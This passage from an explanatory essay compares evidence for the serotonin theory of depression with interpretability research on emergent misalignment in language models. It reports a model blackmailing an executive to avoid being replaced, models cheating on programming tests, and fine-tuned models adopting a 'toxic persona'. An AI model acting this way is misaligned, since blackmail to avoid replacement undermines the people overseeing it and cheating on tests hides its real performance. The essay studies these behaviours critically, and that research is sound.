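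In a further experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and then removed the instruction from the data. The lists contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on them, most clearly when the test questions were formatted like the training data.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task changed the model's answers to many kinds of question. This could be because all those answers depend on one thing inside the model, or because many separate changes happen together during fine-tuning. The breadth of the effect made it natural to look for a single cause, but Betley and colleagues did not identify a mechanism, and they say that substantial gaps remain in understanding why the effect occurs and under what conditions.

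### Sparse autoencoders and the "toxic persona"

To compute a difference in means, researchers must already know which contrast they are interested in. A sparse autoencoder needs no such contrast. It is a small network that learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few parts. One half of it, the encoder, turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

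h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each f measures how active that direction is for the current token. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activation while keeping the number of active directions small. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1, for example, has about 131,000 directions and allows 64 to be active at a time. Because so few are active together, many of them come to respond to one recognisable kind of text. Researchers label each direction by reading the passages on which it is most active, often with help from another model. The labels are therefore interpretations, and a direction may respond to something its label leaves out.

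Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this tool at OpenAI to look for what fine-tuning changes. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million directions on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training. Their search then had four steps:

1. They measured how active each direction was on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad data.
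2. They kept the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 percent of answers incoherent.
4. They read the passages on which the ten were most active.

The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned versions of the model away from it made them less misaligned. The rise in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. These results are much better evidence than a correlation alone, because steering changed the behaviour in both directions.

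Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during its original training, some of them bad, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the bad characters because they make such advice more likely. They call this a "plausible explanation", and they do not attribute all the misbehaviour to one feature. Six of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or something close to it. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models' patterns of misbehaviour matched the pattern that any single feature produced. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour.

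The toxic persona feature was also unusually active in some models that showed no misalignment on the main test. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, though that version did worse on separate tests of deception. Wang and colleagues see the feature as a possible early warning. That is reasonable, but the same results suggest that a moderate rise in the feature isn't enough to produce the broad misbehaviour it is supposed to explain.

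Other groups reached similar results by different methods. Soligo and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, used differences in means to find a direction. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Haseeb and Tahir later found that three attention heads were among the five most important in each of three separately fine-tuned models. Both results suggest that different kinds of bad training data act through similar mechanisms. But Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, so their general direction is not the only one that affects the behaviour.

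A general direction may combine several mechanisms and still be a convenient way to change a model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues' *Persona vectors* (2025) identifies directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and a tendency to invent facts. As Marks and colleagues describe this work, steering along one of these directions induces the trait. Training data, written instructions and examples in a conversation can also move the model along that direction. The "evil" direction breaks down into smaller features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

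### Steering single features in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned versions of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and other versions on good answers about the same subjects. By comparing the harmful and the good versions, they could set aside changes that came only from the subject. They then chose about 30 features per model by hand. Most had descriptions that mentioned such things as manipulation, sarcasm or attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Steering the well-behaved versions with one feature at a time gave these results:

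| Model | Features tried | Features that induced misalignment | Label of the strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered with it | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic Praise | 25% | 23–27% |
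| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian Strategist | 16% | 21–27% |

The 62 percent comes from one exceptional feature. About four-fifths of the hand-picked features did not induce misalignment, and the average best rate in the three smaller models was between 2 and 5 percent. When the researchers steered those models with randomly chosen features that had also changed during fine-tuning, the average was 0.2 percent or less. The strong effects therefore depend on which feature the researchers steer.

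Steering could also reduce misaligned answers. In Gemma 2, weakening a feature labelled "Megalomaniacal Declarations" cut them to about 1 percent. Strengthening features that harmful fine-tuning had made less active worked about as well. In the medical version of Llama, strengthening one such feature, related to the assistant's role, cut the rate from 23 to 2 percent.

Vetter and colleagues conclude that persona features mediate emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning produces the misbehaviour through these features. Some of their own findings don't support so strong a conclusion. The features that rose most during fine-tuning were not the ones that induced the most misalignment when steered. And suppressing the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it in the fine-tuned versions. If a feature can produce misbehaviour but suppressing it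 doesn't stop the misbehaviour that fine-tuning produced, fine-tuning probably works at least partly through something else.

The strength of the steering is another problem. For each feature, the researchers used whatever strength produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 percent of the answers incoherent. This shows what a feature can do, but it doesn't reproduce the change that fine-tuning makes. Gemma 3's strongest feature produced far more misalignment than fine-tuning did, so the steering probably differed from the natural change in size, kind or both. Shih and colleagues' translation experiment is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because its steering vectors were many times longer than the natural difference. A fairer test would raise the feature by as much as fine-tuning raises it and compare the resulting rates of misalignment.

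### Desperation and blackmail

Studies of emergent misalignment use models that researchers have deliberately trained on bad data. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each emotion. They then derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on these stories.

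The researchers also checked the vectors on other texts, including one in which a user says how much of the painkiller Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number had changed, so the vectors were not just responding to emotional words.

In the best-known experiment, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was especially active as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*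 (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. The released version rarely attempts blackmail.

Other emotions had less orderly effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Steering away from nervousness also increased blackmail. In a separate test, the model faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Steering towards desperation made it cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. Steering away from calm also made it cheat more often, but its text filled with outbursts in capital letters.

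Anthropic calls these representations "functional", meaning that they influence behaviour, and says its results do not show whether the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even this wording goes too far. They argue that fear in people narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no sign of a comparable reorganisation in the model. That dispute is about the meaning of "emotion" and doesn't affect the finding that steering changed the rate of blackmail.

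For a causal claim, it matters more what the "desperate" vector represents. Anthropic presents the steering experiment as a test of whether the vector drives the blackmail or is merely correlated with it. But the vector could also change the behaviour because it contains part of another representation that normally drives it. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model may represent situations rather than emotions. Stories about desperate people are usually also about people running out of options, so a vector derived from them will include both the emotion and the situation. Steering along it might then increase blackmail by making the model act as if it had few options left, even if desperation itself plays no part.

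Peiris supports this argument with Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The "desperate" vector became more active before the model cheated and less active once it had found a solution, even an illegitimate one. In other episodes, steering with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering with vectors for negative emotions reduced them. Peiris thinks a theory based on situations explains this pattern more simply than one based on emotions. That may be right, but the idea of a "situation" is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern after the fact.

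Peiris also proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed some of these episodes, but its report gives sparse autoencoder features for them and no emotion measurements. If features for concealment were active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, then using emotion vectors to monitor models for signs of trouble, as Anthropic suggests, would miss something that matters for safety.

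### The persona selection model

Finding a direction does not explain why training a model on computer code should affect what it says about politics. The most developed explanation is Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, which treats the Assistant that users talk to as one of many characters a model can simulate. To predict what a training example will do, they recommend asking what sort of character would give this answer to this request. Someone who puts security flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless. Training on such answers therefore makes the Assistant more like such a person, who would also answer questions about politics differently.

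This account explains why the insecure code had no broad effect when the user had asked for it, since providing flawed code for a lesson is not a sign of bad character. Developers can prevent broad misalignment in the same way, by rewriting the training requests to ask for the bad behaviour. This method is called inoculation prompting.

In the persona selection model, the directions are also part of a causal chain. The original training creates representations of villains and other characters, fine-tuning on bad examples makes some of these representations more active, and the Assistant then behaves like those characters on any subject. Some evidence supports each part of the chain. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature with an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, so the representation probably existed before the bad fine-tuning. They also trained a reasoning model by rewarding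 insecure code. The intermediate steps it wrote out before answering sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment even in a model that had not been trained as an assistant, so the effect does not depend on that training.

To find the source of the villain features, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many of these documents were about villainous characters, domination or abuse. Fine-tuning on human-written documents from this search, paired with matching requests, did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate was under 5 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced misalignment in up to 10 percent of answers, compared with up to 4 percent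 when the source documents were chosen at random. The content therefore mattered, but so did either the form of the answers or the fact that a model had written them. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the effective examples attach an existing character to the assistant's role. This would fit the persona selection model, but their experiment does not test it directly.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested the role of character more directly. They fine-tuned two models to answer everyday questions in an "evil" character, and compared them with models fine-tuned on advice that was simply wrong. The wrong advice produced almost no misalignment, while the evil answers produced much more and left general knowledge nearly intact. This shows that a model can learn a character from one subject and apply it to others. It is weaker evidence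 about the original form of emergent misalignment, where the training data contained only flawed code and no openly malicious text. Su and colleagues do not claim that character is the only hidden variable behind misalignment.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers, and they describe rival views in which the underlying model has goals of its own that no character explains. They warn of a streetlight effect. Representations left over from the original training may be easier to interpret than those that arise later, so researchers may keep finding characters because those are what their methods can detect.

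Few observations would count clearly against the persona selection model. Language models make some errors that no person would make, such as insisting that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then that it is correct. Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to failed attempts to portray a character. They may be right, but this allowance lets the account fit both humanlike and unhumanlike behaviour. Schildkraut's "some, if not all" protected the catecholamine hypothesis in a similar way. The persona selection model is easier to test on the effects of training. For example, it predicts that changing only the request will change what the model learns.

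### The same inference as with antidepressants

Psychiatrists in the 1960s reasoned from the effects of drugs on mood to a possible cause of depression. Researchers on emergent misalignment reason in a similar way. They find a direction that produces misbehaviour when added and reduces it when subtracted, and propose that misbehaviour arises from a change along that direction. Both groups rely mainly on evidence from an intervention that works to draw conclusions about what happens when no one intervenes.

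The evidence about models is much stronger. Schildkraut had to study norepinephrine through patients' urine, whereas Wang and colleagues could measure a feature directly in every model they studied, and could strengthen or weaken it. Vetter and colleagues could also check for a selection bias like the one in the search for drugs that block monoamine oxidase. They had selected features whose descriptions suggested bad character, which could have made bad character look more important than it is. But they also steered with randomly chosen features, and these almost never worked.

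A remedy for a model's misbehaviour, like aspirin for a headache, need not act on the cause. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. Within 35 training steps, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.5 percent. This does not show that a lack of health advice caused the misalignment, because the researchers had caused it themselves with the insecure code.

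Another of Vetter and colleagues' results resembles the argument from antidepressants even more closely. In Gemma 2, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty less active, and strengthening that feature reduced misaligned answers from 27.5 to 1.25 percent. The reasoning behind the monoamine hypothesis would imply that the model was misaligned because it had too little polite uncertainty. This shortage is better supported than the shortage of norepinephrine was in 1965, because the researchers had measured it. But weakening the "Megalomaniacal Declarations" feature in the same model worked about as well, just as antidepressants that act on different messengers work about as well as each other. The success of either intervention therefore cannot show which of the two changes, if either, was producing the harmful answers.

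## Measuring the suspected cause in patients and in models

Drugs and steering vectors can suggest what causes a problem, but a more direct test is to look for the suspected cause in cases where no one has intervened. If a shortage of serotonin or norepinephrine produces depression, untreated patients should have less of that neurotransmitter at their synapses than other people. Psychiatrists have looked for that difference for more than fifty years and still disagree about whether it exists, mostly because they have had to rely on indirect measurements. Researchers who study language models can read every activation exactly, but they have difficulty working out what an activation means.

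### MHPG and the brain's share of it

The gap at a synapse is about 20 millionths of a millimetre wide, and a messenger stays in it only briefly before the cell takes it back. Researchers could measure monoamines in an animal by removing its brain, but they had no comparable method for a living person. Instead, they measured the substances left when the body breaks monoamines down, assuming that a brain that releases more of the messenger leaves more of these substances behind.

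For norepinephrine, the most popular substitute was a breakdown product called MHPG, which researchers measured in urine. *The Structure of Psychopharmacological Revolutions* (Healy, 1987) reviews the findings. In 1972 a group led by James Maas reported that depressed people excreted less MHPG than others. The group soon added that exercise did not affect the measurement, and that patients with low MHPG responded well to imipramine but not to amitriptyline, another tricyclic. If these findings had held up, doctors could have used a urine test to decide which drug to prescribe.

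Later studies found that MHPG does change with physical activity, as well as with diet, time of day, weight, age, sex, alcohol, nicotine and the acidity of the urine. Levels also vary widely among healthy people. Depressed people often eat less and move more slowly or more restlessly than usual, so a low reading could be a result of the illness.

Most MHPG also comes from outside the brain. Healy cites an estimate that the brain supplies no more than 20 percent of the MHPG in urine. *Disposition and Metabolism of MHPG in Humans* also puts the share below 20 percent, and concludes that urine cannot be used to measure norepinephrine in the brain. *Measurement of Noradrenaline and Serotonin Metabolites With Internal Jugular Vein Sampling* puts the brain's share of MHPG in blood plasma at 10 percent at most. The main source is the sympathetic nerves, which run throughout the body and help control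 functions such as heart rate.

If the brain supplies 20 of every 100 units of a person's MHPG, and its output falls by a quarter, from 20 units to 15, the total falls only to 95. A drop of about 6 percent in the rest of the body's output, from 80 units to 75, would have the same effect. A large change in the brain would therefore be hard to detect, and a small change elsewhere could be mistaken for it. Schildkraut's early measurements of VMA have the same weakness, because the body turns more than half of its MHPG into VMA.

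The results were mixed, as one would expect. Schildkraut and his colleagues reported low MHPG in some groups of patients in 1978, but Healy thinks their only clear finding was that levels were normal in patients with "endogenous" depression, meaning depression that seemed to come from within. These patients usually responded best to antidepressants. A large study by the National Institute of Mental Health later found that MHPG did not predict who would respond to treatment. These findings count against MHPG as a test for depression, but they are weak evidence against the catecholamine hypothesis, because a normal MHPG level is as poor a guide to the brain as a low one.

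### Substitutes for serotonin

Serotonin breaks down into 5-HIAA, but less than 10 percent of the 5-HIAA in plasma and urine comes from the brain. Serotonin in a blood sample comes mainly from platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, which release it during the blood draw. Spinal fluid is a better source because it is in contact with the fluid around brain cells, but collecting it requires a needle in the lower back, so studies have been small. The serotonin in fluid from the lower back also comes more from nerve endings in the spinal cord than from the brain. *Serotonin and Depression* (2005) describes early comparisons of suicidal patients with other people as very small and poorly controlled, with mixed results.

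Brain scanning allowed researchers to study the living brain more directly. In positron emission tomography (PET), they inject a radioactive tracer that sticks to one kind of protein, and a scanner detects where it collects. The tracers used most often in depression research stick to either the serotonin transporter or a receptor called 5-HT1A. The scans measure how much tracer binds to the protein, and researchers have to draw conclusions about serotonin itself from that.

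Gene studies are even less direct, but neither depression nor its treatment can change the genes a person inherits, and researchers can collect DNA from very large numbers of people. Most of these studies concern a stretch of DNA that controls production of the serotonin transporter and comes in a short and a long version. Researchers proposed that the short version makes depression more likely, at least in people who have been through severe stress. This proposal never fit well with the idea of a serotonin shortage, because the short version leads cells to make less of the transporter, which should leave more serotonin in the gap between neurons.

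### The umbrella review of 2022

In July 2022 the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff and five co-authors brought these lines of research together. Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *The serotonin theory of depression*, carried out an umbrella review, which mostly summarises existing reviews and not individual experiments. They found 361 publications, of which 17 met their criteria, and rated how certain the evidence was in each of six areas:

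| Kind of evidence | Largest analysis | Main finding | Certainty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serotonin or 5-HIAA in body fluids | 1,002 people (5-HIAA) | No association with depression | Moderate, for no effect |
| 5-HT1A receptor | 561 people | No difference, or less binding in some brain areas | Very low, for *increased* serotonin activity |
| Serotonin transporter | 1,845 people | Less binding in some brain areas | Very low, for *increased* serotonin activity |
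| Lowering serotonin by depleting tryptophan, its raw material | 566 healthy volunteers | No effect on mood in most volunteers | Very low, for no effect or for an effect in vulnerable people |
| Transporter gene | 115,257 people | No association with depression | High, for no effect |
| Transporter gene combined with stress | 115,249 people | No combined effect | High, for no effect |

The first row also includes an analysis of serotonin in the blood of postmenopausal women. Depressed women had slightly less of it, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Antidepressant use explained the difference better than depression did. Women who took antidepressants had less serotonin in their blood whether or not they were depressed, and depressed women who did not take them were no different from other women. Platelets collect serotonin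 through the same transporter that SSRIs block, so SSRIs would be expected to lower the amount in the blood.

The gene studies are the strongest part of the review. An earlier analysis of about 8,500 people had found that each copy of the short version of the gene raised the odds of depression by 16 percent. The two largest and most careful studies found no increase. Earlier work had also found a small combined effect of the gene and stress, with an odds ratio of 1.18, where 1 means no effect. One of the two later studies estimated this ratio at 1.05, with a margin of error from 0.91 to 1.21. That result alone cannot rule out the earlier figure, but the larger study's estimate, for childhood trauma, was 0.998. Tens of thousands of people had taken part in the studies that seemed to show an effect, so having many participants had not prevented a misleading result.

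Moncrieff and colleagues concluded that there is no consistent evidence of an association between serotonin and depression, and that the evidence does not support the idea that low serotonin causes it. The first claim is broader, because serotonin could differ in depressed people without causing their depression. Most of the argument that followed was about the first claim.

### The replies

The strongest objection in *A leaky umbrella has little value* (Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues, 2023), a response by 35 researchers, is to how the review interprets brain scans. Some 5-HT1A receptors sit on the cells that release serotonin and act as a brake, so a cell with fewer of them would release more. Moncrieff and colleagues were thinking of these receptors when they took low binding as a sign of *increased* serotonin activity. But most 5-HT1A receptors are on the receiving cells, where having fewer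 receptors would weaken the serotonin signal. Low binding on a scan could therefore mean either more or less serotonin activity.

Researchers do not even agree that binding to this receptor is low in depressed patients. Most calculate it by comparing a brain area with a reference area that they assume has no such receptors. *Fifty years on* (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023) describes a group that found less binding in depressed patients when it used this method, but more when it used blood samples instead. The paper recommends suspending judgement about the receptor until better tracers are available.

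The transporter results are more consistent. All three analyses in the umbrella review found less binding in the midbrain and the amygdala, an area involved in emotion. Moncrieff and colleagues suspected that earlier treatment with antidepressants was responsible, but Jauhar and colleagues point out that in one analysis 149 of the 364 patients had never taken any. The lower binding could mean that each cell has fewer transporters, in which case more serotonin may stay in the gap, or that there are fewer serotonin cells, in which case there is probably less serotonin too. A more recent review, *Neurochemical and Energetic Alterations in Depression*, lists about a dozen areas where depressed patients have less receptor or transporter binding, but this does not settle which explanation is right.

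Jauhar and colleagues also criticise the review for leaving out studies of blood levels of tryptophan, which the brain needs to make serotonin. Depressed people have less tryptophan in their blood, by 0.45 standard deviations on average and by 0.84 among those who take no medication. But tryptophan comes only from food, and loss of appetite is a symptom of depression, so the shortage may be another consequence of the illness. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning cite two later analyses that found similar differences, but acknowledge that neither the cause of the shortage nor its role in depression is well understood. They add that in four studies, unmedicated depressed patients released less of the hormone prolactin than other people did when given drugs that block the serotonin transporter, which suggests a weaker response to serotonin somewhere in the system.

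Other objections concern method. The reviewers rated certainty with their own version of a standard scale, which they added after registering their plan. They checked for possible distortion by antidepressants only in studies that had found an effect, although the drugs can also hide one. Möller and Falkai (2023), in *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, repeat several of these points and argue that the serotonin theory is a bundle of related hypotheses, which is harder to refute than a single one. They also note that serotonin in plasma does not reflect serotonin in the brain, and that the level of 5-HIAA in spinal fluid depends on how far down the spine the doctor inserts the needle.

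These last points weaken the review's negative findings. The review has moderate certainty that 5-HIAA levels are normal in depressed people, but we should be less certain that their brains have enough serotonin. This doesn't help the serotonin theory, though, because a measurement too crude to rule out a shortage can't show that there is one either.

In *Contradictory responses to our review of serotonin and depression*, Moncrieff (2023) answers that the team registered its plan in advance, used accepted methods and did not miss relevant studies. She adds that even if every criticism were correct, it would not establish a link between low serotonin and depression. This defends the review's conclusion about causes well, but its critics hardly dispute that conclusion. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning say that the differences they describe are not necessarily causal. The reply is less effective in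 defending the claim that there is no consistent evidence of any association, because the results for blood tryptophan and the transporter are fairly consistent. In a later reply, *Wishful thinking dressed up in scientific terminology*, Moncrieff (2025) grants that whether serotonin is altered in depression is technically still an open question, since no one can prove a negative.

### Imaging the release of serotonin

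A newer type of scan comes closer to measuring serotonin itself. It requires a tracer that the brain's own serotonin can push off a receptor, so a fall in binding shows how much serotonin the cells have released. Most serotonin tracers do not respond this way. The method took more than 20 years to develop, according to *New support for a serotonin deficit in depression*, which announced the first results in patients.

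In *Brain Serotonin Release Is Reduced in Patients With Depression*, Erritzoe, Godlewska and colleagues (2023) scanned 17 depressed patients who were not taking antidepressants and 20 healthy people. They then gave each person amphetamine, which makes cells release serotonin, and scanned them again three hours later. The scans measured the binding of a tracer, which falls when serotonin rises. Binding in the frontal cortex fell by an average of 15 percent in the healthy group but 6.5 percent in the patients. The researchers called this "clear evidence" of a fault in serotonin signalling.

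The evidence is much weaker than that. The difference between the two averages was smaller than the typical variation within either group, and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The psychologist Eiko Fried (2022), who examined an early version of the paper, pointed out that the difference became significant only after the researchers excluded one patient. The researchers had also expected patients with more severe depression to release less serotonin, but found no such relationship.

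The patients were unusual too. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Researchers claim to have first direct evidence serotonin release is reduced* reports that five of the 17 had depression linked to Parkinson's disease, which can itself impair the serotonin system. The patients were on average 12 years older than the healthy group.

Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, one of whom was an author of the study, call for a replication. None in depressed patients appears to have followed, although *Role of Serotonin in the Neurobiology of Schizophrenia* (Osugo, Whitehurst and colleagues, 2025) has since studied serotonin release in another disorder. *Dynamics of human serotonin synthesis differentially link to reward anticipation and feedback* explains that current tracers need a powerful drug to produce a visible change, so the scans measure how much serotonin a brain can release on amphetamine. Even a successful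 replication would therefore leave a gap in the argument, because a brain may release a different amount on an ordinary day.

Researchers still disagree about whether the serotonin system differs in depressed people, whether any difference means too little serotonin or too much, and whether it comes before the illness or results from it. They agree more about the simple version of the theory. *Dummies Guide to “The British Professor Leading the Controversial Backlash Against Antidepressants”*, an article critical of Moncrieff, says researchers have known for decades that the evidence does not support a plain shortage of serotonin at the synapse.

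### Probes and what they detect

A researcher studying a language model can save every activation, run the same text again and get the same numbers, so there is no equivalent to the problem of reaching the synapse. But the researcher still has to infer whether those numbers represent something like dishonesty.

One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a property from activations. To build one for dishonesty, researchers might collect 1,000 answers, label each as honest or dishonest, and record the model's activation for each at one layer. The probe learns a weight w for every entry h of the activation, plus a constant b:

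score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

A positive score means "dishonest" and a negative one "honest". The researchers then test the probe on answers that were not used to train it. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so training a probe is another way of finding one.

Like a difference in means, a probe may pick up something that is only correlated with the property it is named after. If most of the dishonest answers were sales pitches and most of the honest ones came from encyclopaedias, a probe could score well by recognising sales pitches. Testing it on honest sales pitches would expose the mistake, but testing it on new answers from the same two sources would not. Researchers make the same kind of error when they take a fall in MHPG for a fall in the brain's norepinephrine and the patient has only been less active. The error is easier to fix in a model, because researchers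 can write whatever test cases they need.

Other errors require a comparison with something that should not work. Researchers can shuffle the labels, so that "honest" and "dishonest" no longer mean anything, and train the probe again. A probe with several thousand weights can fit 1,000 random labels perfectly, so its accuracy on its training data is uninformative. On new answers, a probe trained on shuffled labels should be right about half the time. But if the researchers try 30 layers and report the best one, the best result with shuffled labels will be somewhat above half, and the probe trained on the real labels has to beat that figure.

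Researchers can check whether the chosen direction is special by comparing it with random directions. Two sets of texts usually differ in many ways, so a random direction may also separate them a little. The same comparison is useful in steering, because a large push in any direction may disturb a model enough to change its answers.

An untrained network with random weights has learned nothing, so it cannot have a concept of honesty. If a probe works as well on this network as on the trained one, its success on the trained network does not show that the model learned the concept.

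### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a demonstration in brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis showed apparent activity in parts of its brain. The researchers had separately tested each of the thousands of small volumes that make up a brain scan. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 50 of every 1,000 tests will seem to show an effect when there is none. The standard correction for multiple tests removed the apparent activity.

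The paper reproduces this mistake in BERT, an early language model from Google, which was given random weights and then processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's internal measurements correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could tell favourable from unfavourable reviews better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success was real and is harder to dismiss.

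To deal with such cases, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on many randomised networks as well as on the trained one, then calculating:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks matched the trained model, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05, provided that none of them matches the trained model. The authors tried this test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

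| Task | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review favourable? | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
| What part of speech is a word? | BERT | Better, most of all in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better, by a smaller margin |
| Where in the world is a named place? | Pythia-160m | Much better, even before the first layer | Final layers clearly better |

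A probe can pick up the sentiment of film reviews even from a random network, because the network still gives each word its own list of numbers. A review that contains "terrible" therefore produces a recognisable pattern, and the probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. The random network only preserves information that was already in the text. This doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its later layers did increasingly better than the random ones, and a larger test might have confirmed the difference.

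In the experiment on places, the researchers randomised Pythia's layers but kept the lists of numbers it had learned for individual words. A probe could predict about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude from these lists alone. The figure fell to about 38 percent after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The results still supported the claim that the model represents geography, but the trained layers contributed much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

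*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar, and argues that even if every study passed it, there would be a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same measurements. In the paper's simplest example, a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and its output is "on" if either of them is on. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and may conclude that A is the mechanism. Another who switches off A will conclude the same about B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. They can settle the matter by forcing A on when the input is off, and then doing the same with B. The output comes on both times, so both components matter. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

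The problem of multiple tests also arises in the search for features of emergent misalignment. Suppose a researcher compares five misaligned models with five aligned ones, looking for a feature that is more active in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. An irrelevant feature has a 1 in 252 chance of passing. In an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, like the one OpenAI used on GPT-4o, that would produce about 8,300 false discoveries if the features varied independently. So the fact that the "toxic persona" feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones means little by itself. It means more here because the OpenAI researchers had chosen the feature for its effects in steering, not for how well it separated the models.

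A network with random weights would be a poor comparison for that research because it cannot write a sentence, harmful or not. The models that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on good advice are a better comparison, although using them does not separate the harmfulness of the bad advice from its other features, such as its tone.

### What correlation has established

Correlational studies have not established that depressed patients have too little serotonin or norepinephrine. They have come close to ruling out one proposed cause, the short version of the serotonin transporter gene, and have found some fairly consistent differences in blood tryptophan and in the transporter. Those differences are compatible with a serotonin shortage, but also with poor appetite or a loss of serotonin cells from some other cause.

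Researchers have established many correlations in language models beyond reasonable doubt. For example, fine-tuning on bad data makes certain features more active, which anyone with access to the model can check. But a probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing, so a direction that tracks misbehaviour is only a candidate for further tests. Finding a correlation in the brain would be a much greater achievement, and a reliable finding that untreated depressed patients release less serotonin would be major news in psychiatry.

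## Removing the suspected cause

Relieving a problem shows only that the intervention acts somewhere on the causal path to it. Removing the suspected cause is a stronger test, because the hypothesis could easily fail it. If one mechanism produces the whole problem, removing that mechanism should eliminate the problem, but part of it should remain if something else can also produce it.

The suspected cause of emergent misalignment is present in the model, so researchers can remove it and see whether the misbehaviour stops. The suspected cause of depression is a shortage, which can be removed only by supplying what is missing, as antidepressants were supposed to do. Psychiatrists therefore did the opposite and lowered people's monoamines. Doing this in healthy people tests whether a shortage is enough to cause depression, while doing it in patients who have recovered on a drug tests whether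 their recovery depends on the monoamine that the drug acts on.

### Drugs that block the production of monoamines

Reserpine depletes serotonin, norepinephrine and dopamine together. Two other drugs, AMPT and PCPA, gave psychiatrists their first chance to lower either serotonin or the catecholamines (norepinephrine and dopamine) without lowering both. AMPT blocks the first step in making catecholamines from the amino acid tyrosine, and PCPA blocks the production of serotonin.

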